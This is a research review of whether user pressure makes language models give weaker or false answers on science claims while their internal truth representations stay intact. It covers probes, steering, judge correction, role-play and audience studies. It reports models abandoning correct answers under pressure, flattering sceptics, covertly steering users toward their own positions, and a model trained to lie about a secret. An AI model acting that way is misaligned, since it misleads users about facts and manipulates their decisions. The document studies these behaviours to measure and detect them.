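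A ceiling on the internal score can hide a fall in it and so create a false override. Suppose a logistic probe's raw sum drops from 8 to 4 when the sceptic is introduced. The sigmoid turns these sums into scores of 0.9997 and 0.982, a fall of less than 0.02. Scores bunched just under 1 are a sign of this problem, and using the raw sums avoids it. Readers' ratings also have a ceiling, but rescaling them can't recover distinctions the readers didn't make.

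Noisy judges usually make a real difference look smaller. Suppose a judge model spots 80% of hedged replies and correctly clears 80% of plain ones. If the tested model really hedges with 10% of neutral users and 60% of sceptics, the judge will report 26% and 56%, so a difference of 50 points becomes 30. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for this using a sample that people have labelled too:

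corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of hedged replies the judge correctly labels as hedged, and specificity is the share of plain replies it correctly labels as plain. For the sceptics, (0.56 + 0.8 − 1)/0.6 recovers the hedging rate of 60%. The people should check each audience's replies separately, because a judge that mistakes a gentle tone for hedging will make more errors on replies to sceptics, which could produce an audience gap where none exists.

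Using too few claims is probably the easiest mistake to make, because a large number of replies can make the sample look bigger than it is. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi, 2026) comes closer to charged subjects than most research by testing how models respond to persuasion about health science, but it used only 12 claims. In a hypothetical study with 12 claims and 50 replies to each, where the claims' average gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2, treating the 600 replies as independent would give a margin of error of about 0.02. The correct margin for claims in general is about 0.13, so a gap of 0.10 could not be distinguished from zero. With 100 claims, the margin would be about 0.04. Ten paraphrases of the MMR claim still count as one claim, and ten claims about warming may count as fewer than ten.

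When a model doesn't know whether a claim is true, its internal score tends to be middling and its answer vague even for neutral users, often with large differences between paraphrases. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained a probe with a separate "neither" class, using statements about invented things such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Such a probe could help identify claims the model knows nothing about, which ordinary probes can only classify as true or false.

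*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) points out that random sampling can also produce a false reply from a model that strongly favours the truthful one, so the tester should repeat each prompt or read the probabilities of the competing answers.

### What a convincing result would report

1. The claims, the answer key, the probe and the layer, all fixed before the final test, and the outcome of that test even if it failed.
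2. The neutral answer and internal score for each claim, with the number of claims excluded because the model didn't know them.
3. The fall in the answer and the fall in the internal score, with the scale both fixed and reset for each audience, and with both frozen and refitted probes.
4. The same figures for uncharged partners, and the charge gap, in probabilities and in log odds.
5. The probe's results on statements where truth and its rivals differ, such as popular falsehoods and attributed opinions.
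6. The judge's error rates for each audience, and margins of error calculated by resampling whole claims.
7. A causal test, with its controls.

The causal test should give different results for the two invented models. If Model B's answer fell because its representation moved, raising its truth score from 0.61 back to 0.90 should restore much of the answer. Model A's truth score is already high, so raising it should do little. Removing A's internal signal that the user is sceptical should restore its answer without changing its truth score. The tester also has to show that lowering the truth score in a neutral conversation weakens A's answer. Otherwise there is no evidence that A ever used the truth score, and so no evidence that the pressure overrode it.

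These predictions may well fail, because accurate probes often steer poorly. In Jayabahu's lying Gemma model, steering along the direction that identified the secret perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that perfectly separated real subjects from invented ones, but steering with it made the model fabricate more.

Controls matter just as much when the push works. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) varied the strength and layer of its pushes over 11,556 generations and found that four random directions worked as well as the probe's. For charged claims, the tester should also push while the model is answering about false claims, because a push that makes the model firmer about everything would raise its endorsement of both the MMR claim and the claim that the aether exists. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*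 (2026) found that sycophantic and factual agreement were separable in the activations, but that its steering direction didn't seem to affect one more than the other.

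## Whether pressure changes the answer alone or the representation too

When a model gives a sceptic a weaker answer about vaccines than it gives a neutral user, pressure may have changed only the answer, or it may also have changed the model's representation of the claim. The two hypotheses make different predictions for a claim such as "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism".

| Comparison | If only the answer changes | If the representation changes too |
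|---|---|---|
| Internal truth score with a sceptic and with a neutral user | About the same | Lower with the sceptic |
| Score with sceptics who get a denial and with sceptics who get the consensus | About the same | Lower where the model gives a denial |
| Scores of claims that follow from it | Unchanged | Lower with the sceptic |
| Answer when asked privately for the model's own view, later in the same conversation | The consensus | Still a hedge or a denial |

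Comparing sceptics with one another is probably the most useful of these checks, because an average over all sceptics could hide a drop in the score that occurs only when the model gives in.

The experiments that bear on the choice used exam questions, trivia and outdated science, so for vaccines or climate they are evidence by analogy.

### Watching the answer form

Wang and colleagues gave seven small open models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. In one version, the user endorsed a randomly chosen wrong answer, as in "I believe the right answer is B". The models then picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%.

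These rates overstate how often a user's opinion overrode a model's knowledge. They cover every question, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, and a model guessing among four options would match the user's answer a quarter of the time.

In other versions, the user claimed some level of expertise, or the prompt attributed both the expertise and the opinion to somebody else. The table gives the share of answers that matched the wrong opinion:

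| Claimed expertise | Llama-3.1-8B, "I believe" | Llama-3.1-8B, "They believe" | Qwen2.5-7B, "I believe" | Qwen2.5-7B, "They believe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 48.7% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 23.5% |
| Intermediate | 47.5% | 37.6% | 38.5% | 31.6% |
| Advanced | 45.8% | 35.3% | 39.5% | 34.1% |

The user's own expertise made little difference in most models, but Pythia, one of the weaker ones, agreed with beginners 51.3% of the time and with experts 58.5%. That 7.2-point gap exceeds the maximum of 4.4 points that Wang and colleagues report. All seven models agreed less when an opinion was introduced with "They believe" than when it was in the first person, by 13.6 points on average according to the paper's summary. Wang and colleagues treat this as an effect of grammar, but changing the pronoun also changes whose opinion it is. Expertise also mattered for third-party opinions in at least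 one model, as Llama followed a third-party expert noticeably more often than a third-party beginner.

To see when the opinion took effect, the researchers took each layer's provisional scores for the four options and rescaled them:

decision score = (option's score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

If options A to D score 2, 5, 3 and 1, B has a decision score of 1 and C has 0.5.

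In Llama, the user's opinion made a difference around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer normally becomes the most likely. Instead, the user's wrong answer was more likely from about layer 19, and the correct answer was not strongly favoured at any layer. This fits poorly with the simplest version of override, in which a model settles on the right answer and then swaps it for the user's. The opinion seems instead to have kept the right answer from forming. But a provisional answer only predicts the next letter, and a truth probe on the same activations might still have separated the right option from the wrong one.

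Wang and colleagues also measured how much the opinion changed the model's predictions at each layer, using Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P · log(P/Q)

Here P is a token's probability without the opinion, Q is its probability with the opinion, and the sum runs over all tokens. Identical predictions give a divergence of 0. If adding the opinion changes the probabilities of two tokens from 90% and 10% to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 1.15. In Llama, the divergence stayed close to zero until the late layers and rose sharply around layer 23, after the preference had shifted. The researchers conclude that the preference shifts first and a deeper change in the representation follows.

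That order may result from the way it was measured. Both measurements use the model's final conversion to words, so neither can detect a change that hasn't yet affected the words. Jain and colleagues compared three modes of sycophancy in a Gemma-2 model by reading the activations directly, and found the reverse order. The modes' activations were furthest apart at layer 18, while the predicted words hardly differed until about layer 23.

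Wang and colleagues then swapped activations between the two kinds of prompt. Copying them from the neutral prompt into the opinionated one cut Llama's agreement by 36%, and copying them the other way raised agreement to 47%. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last, where swapping the activations comes close to swapping the answer. The result shows that the late activations produce the sycophantic answer letter, but it gives little evidence about what the model represented earlier.

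### Signs that the truth survives

The error signal that Pandey traced through twelve models is better evidence for override. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B share the same base weights and differ only in their later training. Sycophantic agreement fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one, yet the components involved barely changed. In the older model, 57 of the 72 attention heads that responded most to a user's error were also among the top 72 for detecting false statements. In the newer model, 51 were. If sycophancy had come from a damaged representation of the facts, reducing it should have changed these heads more. However, the overlap only shows which heads take part, not what truth score they would give a particular claim.

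*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) came close to the causal test that separates the hypotheses. The researchers asked two small models questions about common misconceptions, then expressed doubt about the answers. Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B 51.7%. Steering selected attention heads away from sycophancy lowered these figures to 34.4% and 25.0%. With random steering they were 45.1% and 42.7%, so some of Llama's improvement would have come from any disturbance.

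The researchers also steered Gemma along a direction associated with truthful answers. It got more questions right both before and after the challenge, but was about as likely to abandon a correct answer as it was without steering. Override predicts this, since adding to a truth signal that is already intact shouldn't help. The two directions were also slightly opposed, with an average cosine of −0.22, where 1 means that two directions coincide and 0 means that they are at right angles. But the truthful direction came from single questions, and may not be the one that matters once a user objects.

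*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases where a model's written reasoning stays correct under pressure but its final answer doesn't. In 84% of them, the correct letter was still the most probable one immediately before the model answered, so the failure came very late, in the step from reasoning to answer.

High confidence in a wrong answer doesn't show whether pressure changed the model's representation of the truth or only its answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models which gave up a correct answer assigned an average probability of 0.92 to the wrong one, up from 0.06 before the pressure. This probability measures what the model is about to output, and it would be just as high if the model still represented the truth but completely overrode it.

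### Speaking as Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues applied much stronger pressure than a user's opinion by having Llama-3.3-70B role-play characters who held false beliefs. The 15 characters included Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each, they wrote 120 false claims the character would have believed and 120 false claims on similar topics the character would have rejected. If role-play only weakened the model's distinction between true and false, both sets should score higher on a truth probe. If the model took on the character's beliefs, scores should rise more for the claims the character believed.

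Some versions of the model only received a prompt describing the character. Others were lightly fine-tuned on 300 answers written in character. A deeper method, called Open Character Training, taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trained it on its descriptions of itself in that role. For comparison, the researchers also trained a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Such training can make a model malicious in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment.

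| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Shift in internal truth score | False claims defended when challenged | Further answers consistent with the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts aren't strictly comparable. The +0.05 is the rise in claims the character would have believed. The +0.124 is how much more those claims rose than the rejected ones at layer 30, and at layer 56 the difference was +0.201. The +0.28 comes from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. The 56% and 82% in the bottom row cover a wider range of false statements than the +0.28.

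With a prompt alone, Llama identified itself as the character in all test answers, but its scores changed little. A calibrated figure for prompting is available for the smaller Qwen 3 8B, where believed falsehoods gained only 0.033 more than rejected ones.

To test how firmly a model held a claim, Sturgeon and colleagues had it assert the claim, then replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The lightly fine-tuned Llama defended 64.9% of statements that were true both now and in the character's time, but only 14.2% of the character's false beliefs and 0.5% of falsehoods the character would have rejected. It often retracted a false belief while still speaking in character. It could therefore sound like Darwin while treating his errors differently from his correct beliefs, which fits well with override, where pressure changes only the answer.

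Character training had a deeper effect. Both the model's answers and its internal scores began to shift, although the scores still didn't represent the believed falsehoods as true. The model still defended falsehoods selectively, defending 62.3% of the believed ones and 13.5% of the rejected ones. It also denied modern facts 37.5 points more often than the original model did.

How much a model's answers changed was a poor guide to how much its internal representations changed. Only 6% of the misaligned Llama's answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, yet its internal scores moved more than those of a model that almost always sounded like its character.

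Another result helps explain how a model can play a role without adopting its beliefs. A probe predicted with 95.2% accuracy which falsehoods the character would endorse, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model therefore kept "what Darwin would accept" separate from "what is true". It might well keep "what this user thinks" separate too, but Sturgeon and colleagues did not vary who was asking.

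### Facts and opinions

An error signal might be missing because the model is treating the claim as an opinion, not because the claim's representation has moved. Baez and colleagues trained probes on conversations in which a user pushed back, either against a correction or against the assistant's refusal to take sides. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on factual sycophancy detected opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.91, and the steering directions for the two were closely aligned (cosine 0.84). In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.61 and the cosine was −0.11.

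Steering Llama worked better with two separate directions, each set to its own strength, than with one combined direction. The separate directions reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, while the combined direction reduced them to 11% and 14% at best. Pandey also found the opinion direction nearly at right angles to the factual one in all five models tested, so Gemma-3-12B's shared representation may be the exception. However, the methods differed in that Pandey read the activations at the end of the prompt, while Baez and colleagues read them after the model's reply.

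A tester could apply both of Baez and colleagues' probes to a conversation with Llama about vaccines and autism. If Llama changed its answer under pressure and only the opinion probe responded, that would suggest the model had processed a factual question as a matter of opinion.

### Sycophancy in the text or only inside

With some models, a simple classifier can recognise from the words that the model is giving in to pressure, but with others the activations are much more revealing. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, compared four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on school science questions. Each model was tested only on questions it answered correctly more than half the time when asked neutrally. The user described a personal stake in the topic over several turns, then suggested a wrong answer.

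In one conversation, a user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village and suggested that tidal waves and sedimentation were the typical events at plate boundaries. The model at first favoured the correct answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. Then it wrote a sentence about the village and switched to the user's answer. The log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

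Duszenko calls such a sentence a sycophantic anchor. To find them, Duszenko had the model finish its reasoning 20 times from just before each sentence and 20 times from just after it:

importance = share correct without the sentence − share correct with it

If 16 of the 20 completions are correct before the sentence and 5 are correct after it, the sentence's importance is 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, 87% of the Llama-based model's sycophantic responses contained at least one anchor.

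Duszenko then compared a probe on the activations with a classifier that saw only which words each sentence contained. At a lower threshold of 0.2, their accuracies were:

| Reasoning model | Probe on activations | Classifier on words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-based, 8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen-based, 1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-based, 7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| Falcon-H1R, 7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

Unlike the other models, Falcon keeps some of its running memory in components that the probe didn't read. Duszenko suggests the missing signal is in those components. This is plausible but untested, and the results for Falcon's layer 34 are inconsistent, at 79% in one comparison and chance level in another.

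Llama's 15-point advantage also calls for some caution, because a classifier based on word counts is limited, and a person or a stronger model might notice more in the same sentences. The probe detects commitment to the user's answer, so it can't show whether the model still represented the truth alongside that commitment.

At the end of the prompt, probes could barely predict an anchor in the Llama-based model (55% accuracy), though they did somewhat better in the smallest Qwen-based one (68%). By the end of the anchor sentence, accuracy was between 73% and 78% in all four models. Much of the commitment evidently built up during the reasoning, so a truth probe applied only at the end of the prompt could miss a change in how the model represents the claim a few sentences later.

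### Why the results differ

Prompting and training create different measurement problems. A prompt does not change the model's weights, so the same probe can be used for every prompt. Training can change the truth direction itself, so the result can depend on which probe is used. The direction's cosine with the original averaged 0.40 after character training and 0.82 after light fine-tuning. In Qwen, retrained probes showed that believed falsehoods gained 0.089 over rejected ones after character training and 0.047 after light fine-tuning. The original probe gave 0.050 and 0.089, which reverses the order.

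Refitting a probe can mislead even when only the prompt changes. Across 14 prompts for the deception game that Jayabahu used, a single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000, while refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000. The low refitted scores made it look as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

The length of the conversation matters too. Pandey used a single turn, as did Wang and colleagues, and override fits their results reasonably well. The clearest flips in truth scores came from Lampinen and colleagues' long scripted conversations. Duszenko needed several turns because models usually ignored a bare suggestion.

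*Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers privately questioned model-run agents after many rounds of discussion. When an agent gave a false answer, they asked again for the answer it believed itself. The second answer was still false 86.4% of the time and true only 9.1%. The answers never entered the chat, so they couldn't please the group, and the result looks more like a changed belief than a performance. But the agents still had the last five rounds of discussion in their prompts, so some of the change may have been in-context updating, as Shapira and colleagues argue for sycophancy more generally.

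Researchers also use "probe" for tools that detect different things. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe scores whether a statement is true, Pandey's responds to a user's error, Genadi and colleagues' detects replies that abandon a correct answer, and Duszenko's detects sentences that commit to a wrong one. A sycophancy probe can therefore respond strongly while a truth score doesn't change, without the two results conflicting.

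A probe that detects the right thing can still fail in a new setting. Shapira and colleagues trained a sycophancy probe on prompts that suggested a wrong answer, then applied it to conversations where the user objected after the model answered. The probe still ranked replies fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.8, but its cut-off between sycophantic and honest replies no longer worked. Sturgeon and colleagues found that a truth probe trained on plain text dropped to chance on chat-formatted statements at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, but reached 0.92 at layer 56. The +0.201 for character training at layer 56 is therefore more trustworthy than the +0.124 at layer 30.

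A probe that has stopped working could make a representation look stable, so a flat score should be checked as carefully as a falling one. The role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues is a suitable check because the probe has to identify an answer that the model represents as true but denies in character.

Finally, how much a model has to override depends on the question. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) reports that models tend to keep an answer under pressure when they can check the user's claim, and to follow the user when checking is difficult and they have no verified answer of their own. Override is therefore a more plausible explanation when a model gives way on whether human activity is warming the climate, which it can usually answer correctly, than when it gives way on the share of tropical cyclones that reach the strongest categories. On the cyclone question, it may have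 had no firm representation to override.

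## What inside and outside measurements show on science and policy

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have applied a truth probe to politically charged scientific claims, varied the audience, and compared the probe's scores with the model's answers. Two experiments did part of this. Cheon varied the audience when testing models on climate, vaccines and evolution, but probed for the user's scepticism instead of for truth. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, compared a position read from the models' activations with the advice the models gave, but used questions that have no correct answer.

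Role-play studies provide related evidence. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a truth probe for Gemma 3 27B that scored 0.927 when the model played a flat-earther and 0.993 when it played a conspiracy theorist, where 1 is perfect. But in their experiments, as in those by Sturgeon and colleagues, the false belief belonged to the model's character, not to the user.

### Four levels of doubt

Cheon gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B two kinds of item on each subject. Factual items concerned a settled finding, such as human activity being the dominant driver of warming since 1950. In myth items, the user asserted a common contrarian claim that the model ought to correct. Each item came in five paraphrases, with the user presented as neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical. The question itself could be neutral or lean towards scepticism or alarm. Cheon reports 135,000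 replies in total, but the paper's breakdown of 22,500 for each of three models on each of three subjects adds up to 202,500.

The main measure was how often a reply used phrases that assert the consensus. On climate, Llama's rate rose from 0.066 with neutral users to 0.185 with strongly sceptical ones. Qwen's rose by 0.054 and Mistral's by 0.002. Llama's rates of hedging and false balance didn't change reliably. Concerned users produced almost no change in any model, which is good evidence that the models were responding to scepticism and not just to a more engaged user.

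On climate, Llama did the opposite of what people worried about sycophancy would expect, which Cheon calls "reactive assertion". It's less clear that Llama became firmer about the science. A reply of "Yes, mostly human activity" to a neutral user is firm but may contain none of the counted phrases, while a sceptic gives the model a reason to mention what scientists agree on.

Counting phrases can also miss how a whole reply comes across. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false assertions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, and found that models often surround their disagreement with affirmative phrasing. A reply that opens by praising the user's "great point" about vaccines and cites the consensus in its third sentence would score well on a phrase count. Cheon partly addressed this by showing a judge model pairs of Llama's replies to the same item. The judge rated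 the reply to the sceptic more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, so the shift is probably real but far from uniform.

The effect was much weaker outside climate. The table gives the change in consensus assertion between neutral and strongly sceptical users:

| Model and type of item | Climate | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, facts | +0.112 | +0.049 |
| Llama, myths | +0.133 | −0.050 |
| Qwen, facts | +0.065 | +0.061 |

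On evolution, Llama hardly responded to scepticism about facts, while Qwen asserted the consensus more when correcting myths (+0.126).

Llama's result of −0.050 on vaccine myths is the study's closest result to the expected failure. Llama used fewer consensus phrases when correcting a sceptic than when correcting a neutral user, but this doesn't show that it accepted the myth. The comparison also lacks a properly neutral baseline, because even the "neutral" user asserts the false claim in the myth items. It would therefore miss any weakening of Llama's rebuttal caused by the assertion alone. Having the neutral user ask whether the myth is true would fix this.

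Cheon also combined the three counts into one measure of retreat, adding hedging to false balance and subtracting consensus assertion. For each step up in scepticism, Llama's score on this measure fell by 0.046 on climate and by 0.008 on evolution, and rose by 0.005 on vaccines. The overall vaccine score barely changed because Llama's answers on facts and myths moved in opposite directions. The regression allowed each item to have its own baseline but assumed that all items on a subject respond equally to scepticism, so it probably overstates how precisely the result applies to vaccine claims in general.

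The pattern changed again in longer conversations. Over five turns of mounting scepticism, ending in openly conspiratorial messages, Llama's average assertiveness fell only slightly, from 2.63 to 2.54. Its answers to factual items weakened by 0.38, and a few fell from the top of the scale to the bottom. Its corrections of myths became stronger by 0.50, possibly because a myth gives the model a specific statement to rebut, whereas repeated doubt about a fact doesn't. Cheon acknowledges that each condition had few items, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

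### Whether the probe detects doubt or extra words

Cheon argues that these differences arise because Llama and Qwen register the user's scepticism, as their perfect probe scores suggest, while Mistral, which scored 72%, largely doesn't. The published margins of error (93 to 100% for the perfect scores, 58 to 83% for Mistral) match what the standard formula gives for 50 test prompts, so those scores rest on very few cases. Mistral's 72% was also the best score from 32 layers. Even if the layers were independent tries, at least one would score that high by chance only about 4% of the time, so Mistral's activations probably do carry some information about the user's stance.

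A more serious problem is that the sceptical prompts contained a remark that the neutral ones lacked. A classifier could also score 100% by recognising that remark, without detecting any representation of doubt. The concerned users' prompts would have made a good control because they contain an added remark too, but Cheon used them only to check the models' answers and trained the probe on the neutral and sceptical prompts. Training it to separate concerned from sceptical users, and testing it on phrasings it hadn't seen, would come much closer to isolating scepticism.

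Other researchers have built this kind of control into their training data. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) trained a truth probe on 64 facts in five framings. Each prompt with a false premise was matched with a true-premise version that differed only in one name, so the probe couldn't separate them by whether they contained an assertion. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) did something similar for sycophancy. The user pressed a true or a false version of a fact and the assistant gave the same reply to both, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising agreeable wording in the reply.

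Mistral's low score is odd because the sceptical remark was in its prompt too, so the information must have entered the model. It may have faded by the token and layer where the probe read the activations, or it may have been there in a form that 50 examples were too few to find. Cheon also tried a classifier that can draw curved boundaries. It scored 46%, and Cheon took this as a sign that there was no hidden structure. But a flexible classifier can easily fail when it has thousands of activations and so few examples to learn from.

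The longer conversations also count against the explanation. Cheon classes Qwen as actively robust and suggests such robustness might be expected to generalise. Yet Qwen's answers weakened most over the five turns (−0.22), while those of the "accidentally" robust Mistral grew more assertive (+0.17). If registering scepticism protected a model against it, we would expect the reverse.

A causal test was inconclusive. Cheon copied Llama's activations from the neutral prompt into the sceptical one at the layer identified using the probe. This restored the neutral behaviour in 50% of items, and in 83% of those where the two replies had originally differed. The overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). The positive control also failed, because adding the signal at moderate strength changed nothing and adding it at full strength changed little. Cheon therefore makes no firm causal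 claim.

None of this changes the behavioural results, which remain the best direct evidence on how small open models answer sceptics about charged science. But those results don't include an internal truth score to compare with the answers, so no audience gap can be calculated. Running a checked truth probe on the same prompts would take little compute, and the vaccine-myth prompts given to Llama are the obvious place to start.

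### Why larger tests find more capitulation

In the UNESCO and University College London test that Heath reported, accuracy fell by 31 to 35 points under pressure, whereas Cheon found almost no retreat. The two designs differ in several ways at once:

| | Cheon | UNESCO and University College London |
|---|---|---|
| When the doubt arrives | With the question | After a correct answer |
| What the user doubts | The science | The model's own answer |
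| What counts as a change | Wording and judged assertiveness | Whether the answer is still correct |
| Models challenged | Three small open ones | 15 |

Timing seems the most likely explanation. A user who calls climate change overblown while asking about it expresses a view on the climate. A user who says "I don't think that's right" after an answer also criticizes the model's answer, and preference training may well have taught models to treat such feedback as a request for a different one. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which compares the designs of earlier studies, notes that some put the user's view before an opinion question, where the model has no committed answer to abandon. Researchers often report both kinds of result as "sycophancy".

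Selection may add to the difference. The researchers challenged only answers that the models had got right, so accuracy on those answers could only fall. A model that answers a hard question correctly 80% of the time would appear to abandon a fifth of its correct answers if asked again. Repeating the question without any objection would show how much of the fall came from selection. Selection can't fully explain the fall for well-known facts, which models answer correctly nearly every time.

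The difficulty of the questions matters a great deal. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* reports that models conceded "anchored" facts in 1.3% of cases but endorsed users' personal choices in 77.0% of conversations. Cheon's factual items are among the best-anchored scientific claims, so his results are consistent with the 1.3% figure. The fall of 31 to 35 points is harder to reconcile with that figure, unless the models couldn't easily check many of the climate questions.

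Model size probably isn't the reason. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions with user opinions framed in 21 ways. Opinions swayed all the models, but larger ones resisted wrong opinions better, so if only size mattered, Cheon's small models should have given way more often than the others. Seo and colleagues also found that the user's confidence in stating the opinion and whose opinion it was affected the models, while claimed expertise, authority over the model and social pressure had little effect.

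A tester could find out which difference is responsible by giving the same models the same charged claims and changing only when the sceptics voice their doubt, half in the question and half after the answer. Until somebody does this, it would be a mistake to cite Cheon as evidence that models resist pressure from sceptics, or the UNESCO figures as evidence of how they answer a sceptic's first question.

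### A model's own pick and the advice it gives

Pradhan and colleagues studied disputes that evidence can't settle, using 220 questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software choices and how far to trust AI systems. One asks whether governments should cancel student debt, and another whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. None has a correct answer, so researchers can't probe a model for the truth or score its replies for accuracy.

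The researchers first made each of six models choose between two opposing statements, six times per question. They treated the side it chose as the model's own position, and say explicitly that this means its behaviour when forced to choose, not a belief. Then, in fresh conversations, they used three other kinds of prompt:

- **Advocacy.** The user asks for the strongest argument for one side.
- **Hypothetical.** The user has been asked the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
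- **Advice.** The user faces the decision personally and leans towards one side.

Two judge models scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own pick. Each question then yields two numbers. Here A is the score when the user asks for or leans towards the model's pick, and B is the score when the user is on the other side:

own influence = (A + B) / 2

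ask influence = (A − B) / 2

A model that always argues for whatever the user favours scores A = 4 and B = −4, so its own influence is 0 and its ask influence is 4. At the opposite extreme, Grok 4.6 opposed student debt cancellation at full strength in two of its replies, one to a user who favoured it and one to a user who didn't, so that pair has an own influence of 4 and an ask influence of 0.

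When asked to advocate, all six models argued either side almost equally well, with an average ask influence of 3.87. They differed widely once the user wanted help thinking. These are the results for the hypothetical prompts on public policy:

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
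| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly followed the user. Grok's replies to users who disagreed with its pick were close to neutral on average across the 50 policy questions, with a score of 0.11 when its ask influence is subtracted from its own influence. Pradhan and colleagues describe Grok as overriding the user, which is too strong for these questions as a whole, although Grok did not shift on student debt.

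The models pushed their own side least on policy and over four times as hard on moral dilemmas. Ask influence was about half a point lower for advice than for hypotheticals, meaning the models followed users somewhat less when the decision was the user's own.

In the hypothetical prompts, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when it conflicted with the model's pick, compared with 16% when it matched. Of all these critical replies, 85% never presented a view as the model's own. Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but the label fits some models better than others. Grok gave a verdict in nearly every reply. It rarely called the verdict an opinion, but a user can hardly miss the disagreement when a reply opens with "No".

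### Reading and changing the position

For the three open models, Ministral, Qwen and Muse, the researchers trained a probe to tell whether the side mentioned in a prompt matched the side the model had picked. The result was clearest for Ministral, which followed users' political leanings very closely. The probe identified Ministral's own side on the policy questions with 0.88 accuracy, against a baseline of 0.53. Probes trained on one kind of prompt also worked on the others, and probes trained on four subject areas worked on the fifth.

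The activations therefore carried information about a choice that was nearly absent from the advice. This resembles override, except that this probe learned from the model's own forced choices, whereas a truth probe learns from labels that come from outside the model. It predicts which side Ministral would pick if it had to, but not whether that pick is right. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the probe could also partly track the general character of an assistant. For example, if Ministral tends to pick the more cautious policy, the probe might only be detecting caution in the statement. A classifier that saw only the text would help to rule this out.

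Steering gave evidence that the signal can affect replies. At two layers chosen in advance, the researchers added this to the activations:

−y · k · Δ · d

Here d is the direction that separates agreement from disagreement, Δ is the usual distance between agreement and disagreement along d, and k is the strength of the push. The value of y is 1 when the model's pick matches the user's side and −1 when it doesn't, so the push always goes against the model's own side. At k = 3, Qwen's average score in the hypothetical prompts fell from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's barely changed. A push half as strong had a smaller effect, and an equally strong push in a random direction had almost none.

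About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, and the researchers excluded them. The half-strength result is more convincing for that model because 96% of the replies were kept and they still shifted in the same direction.

Removing the direction left the advice unchanged. Pradhan and colleagues think the model also encodes the same information elsewhere, which is possible. Even so, the experiment shows only that a strong artificial signal of agreement or disagreement can change the advice, not that the model's ordinary signal produces it.

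The researchers also conclude that models don't use the signal when they argue for a side, because steering didn't change those replies. But they steered only when the model was arguing against the side it had picked, and they pushed it towards agreeing with the side it was arguing for. The model was already arguing for that side at nearly full strength, so steering had little room to change the replies. Pushing it towards disagreement would have been a fairer test.

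### Two models that withhold a verdict

Muse and Claude Sonnet 5 look almost identical in their policy advice. Their answers changed little with the user, and both reached no verdict in nearly nine replies out of ten. In 282 scored policy replies, Muse never stated a view as its own. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4%. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse generally conceals a strong position, while Sonnet withholds a weak one.

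The forced choices are evidence that the two models differ, but they are not enough to show concealment. Muse might just write emphatically whenever it has to choose, even on questions where a small change in wording would make it pick the other side. The internal evidence is also weakest for Muse. A detector built from its probe caught only 51% of the conversations where the user leaned against Muse's pick, and wrongly flagged 34% of the rest. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same check on Sonnet.

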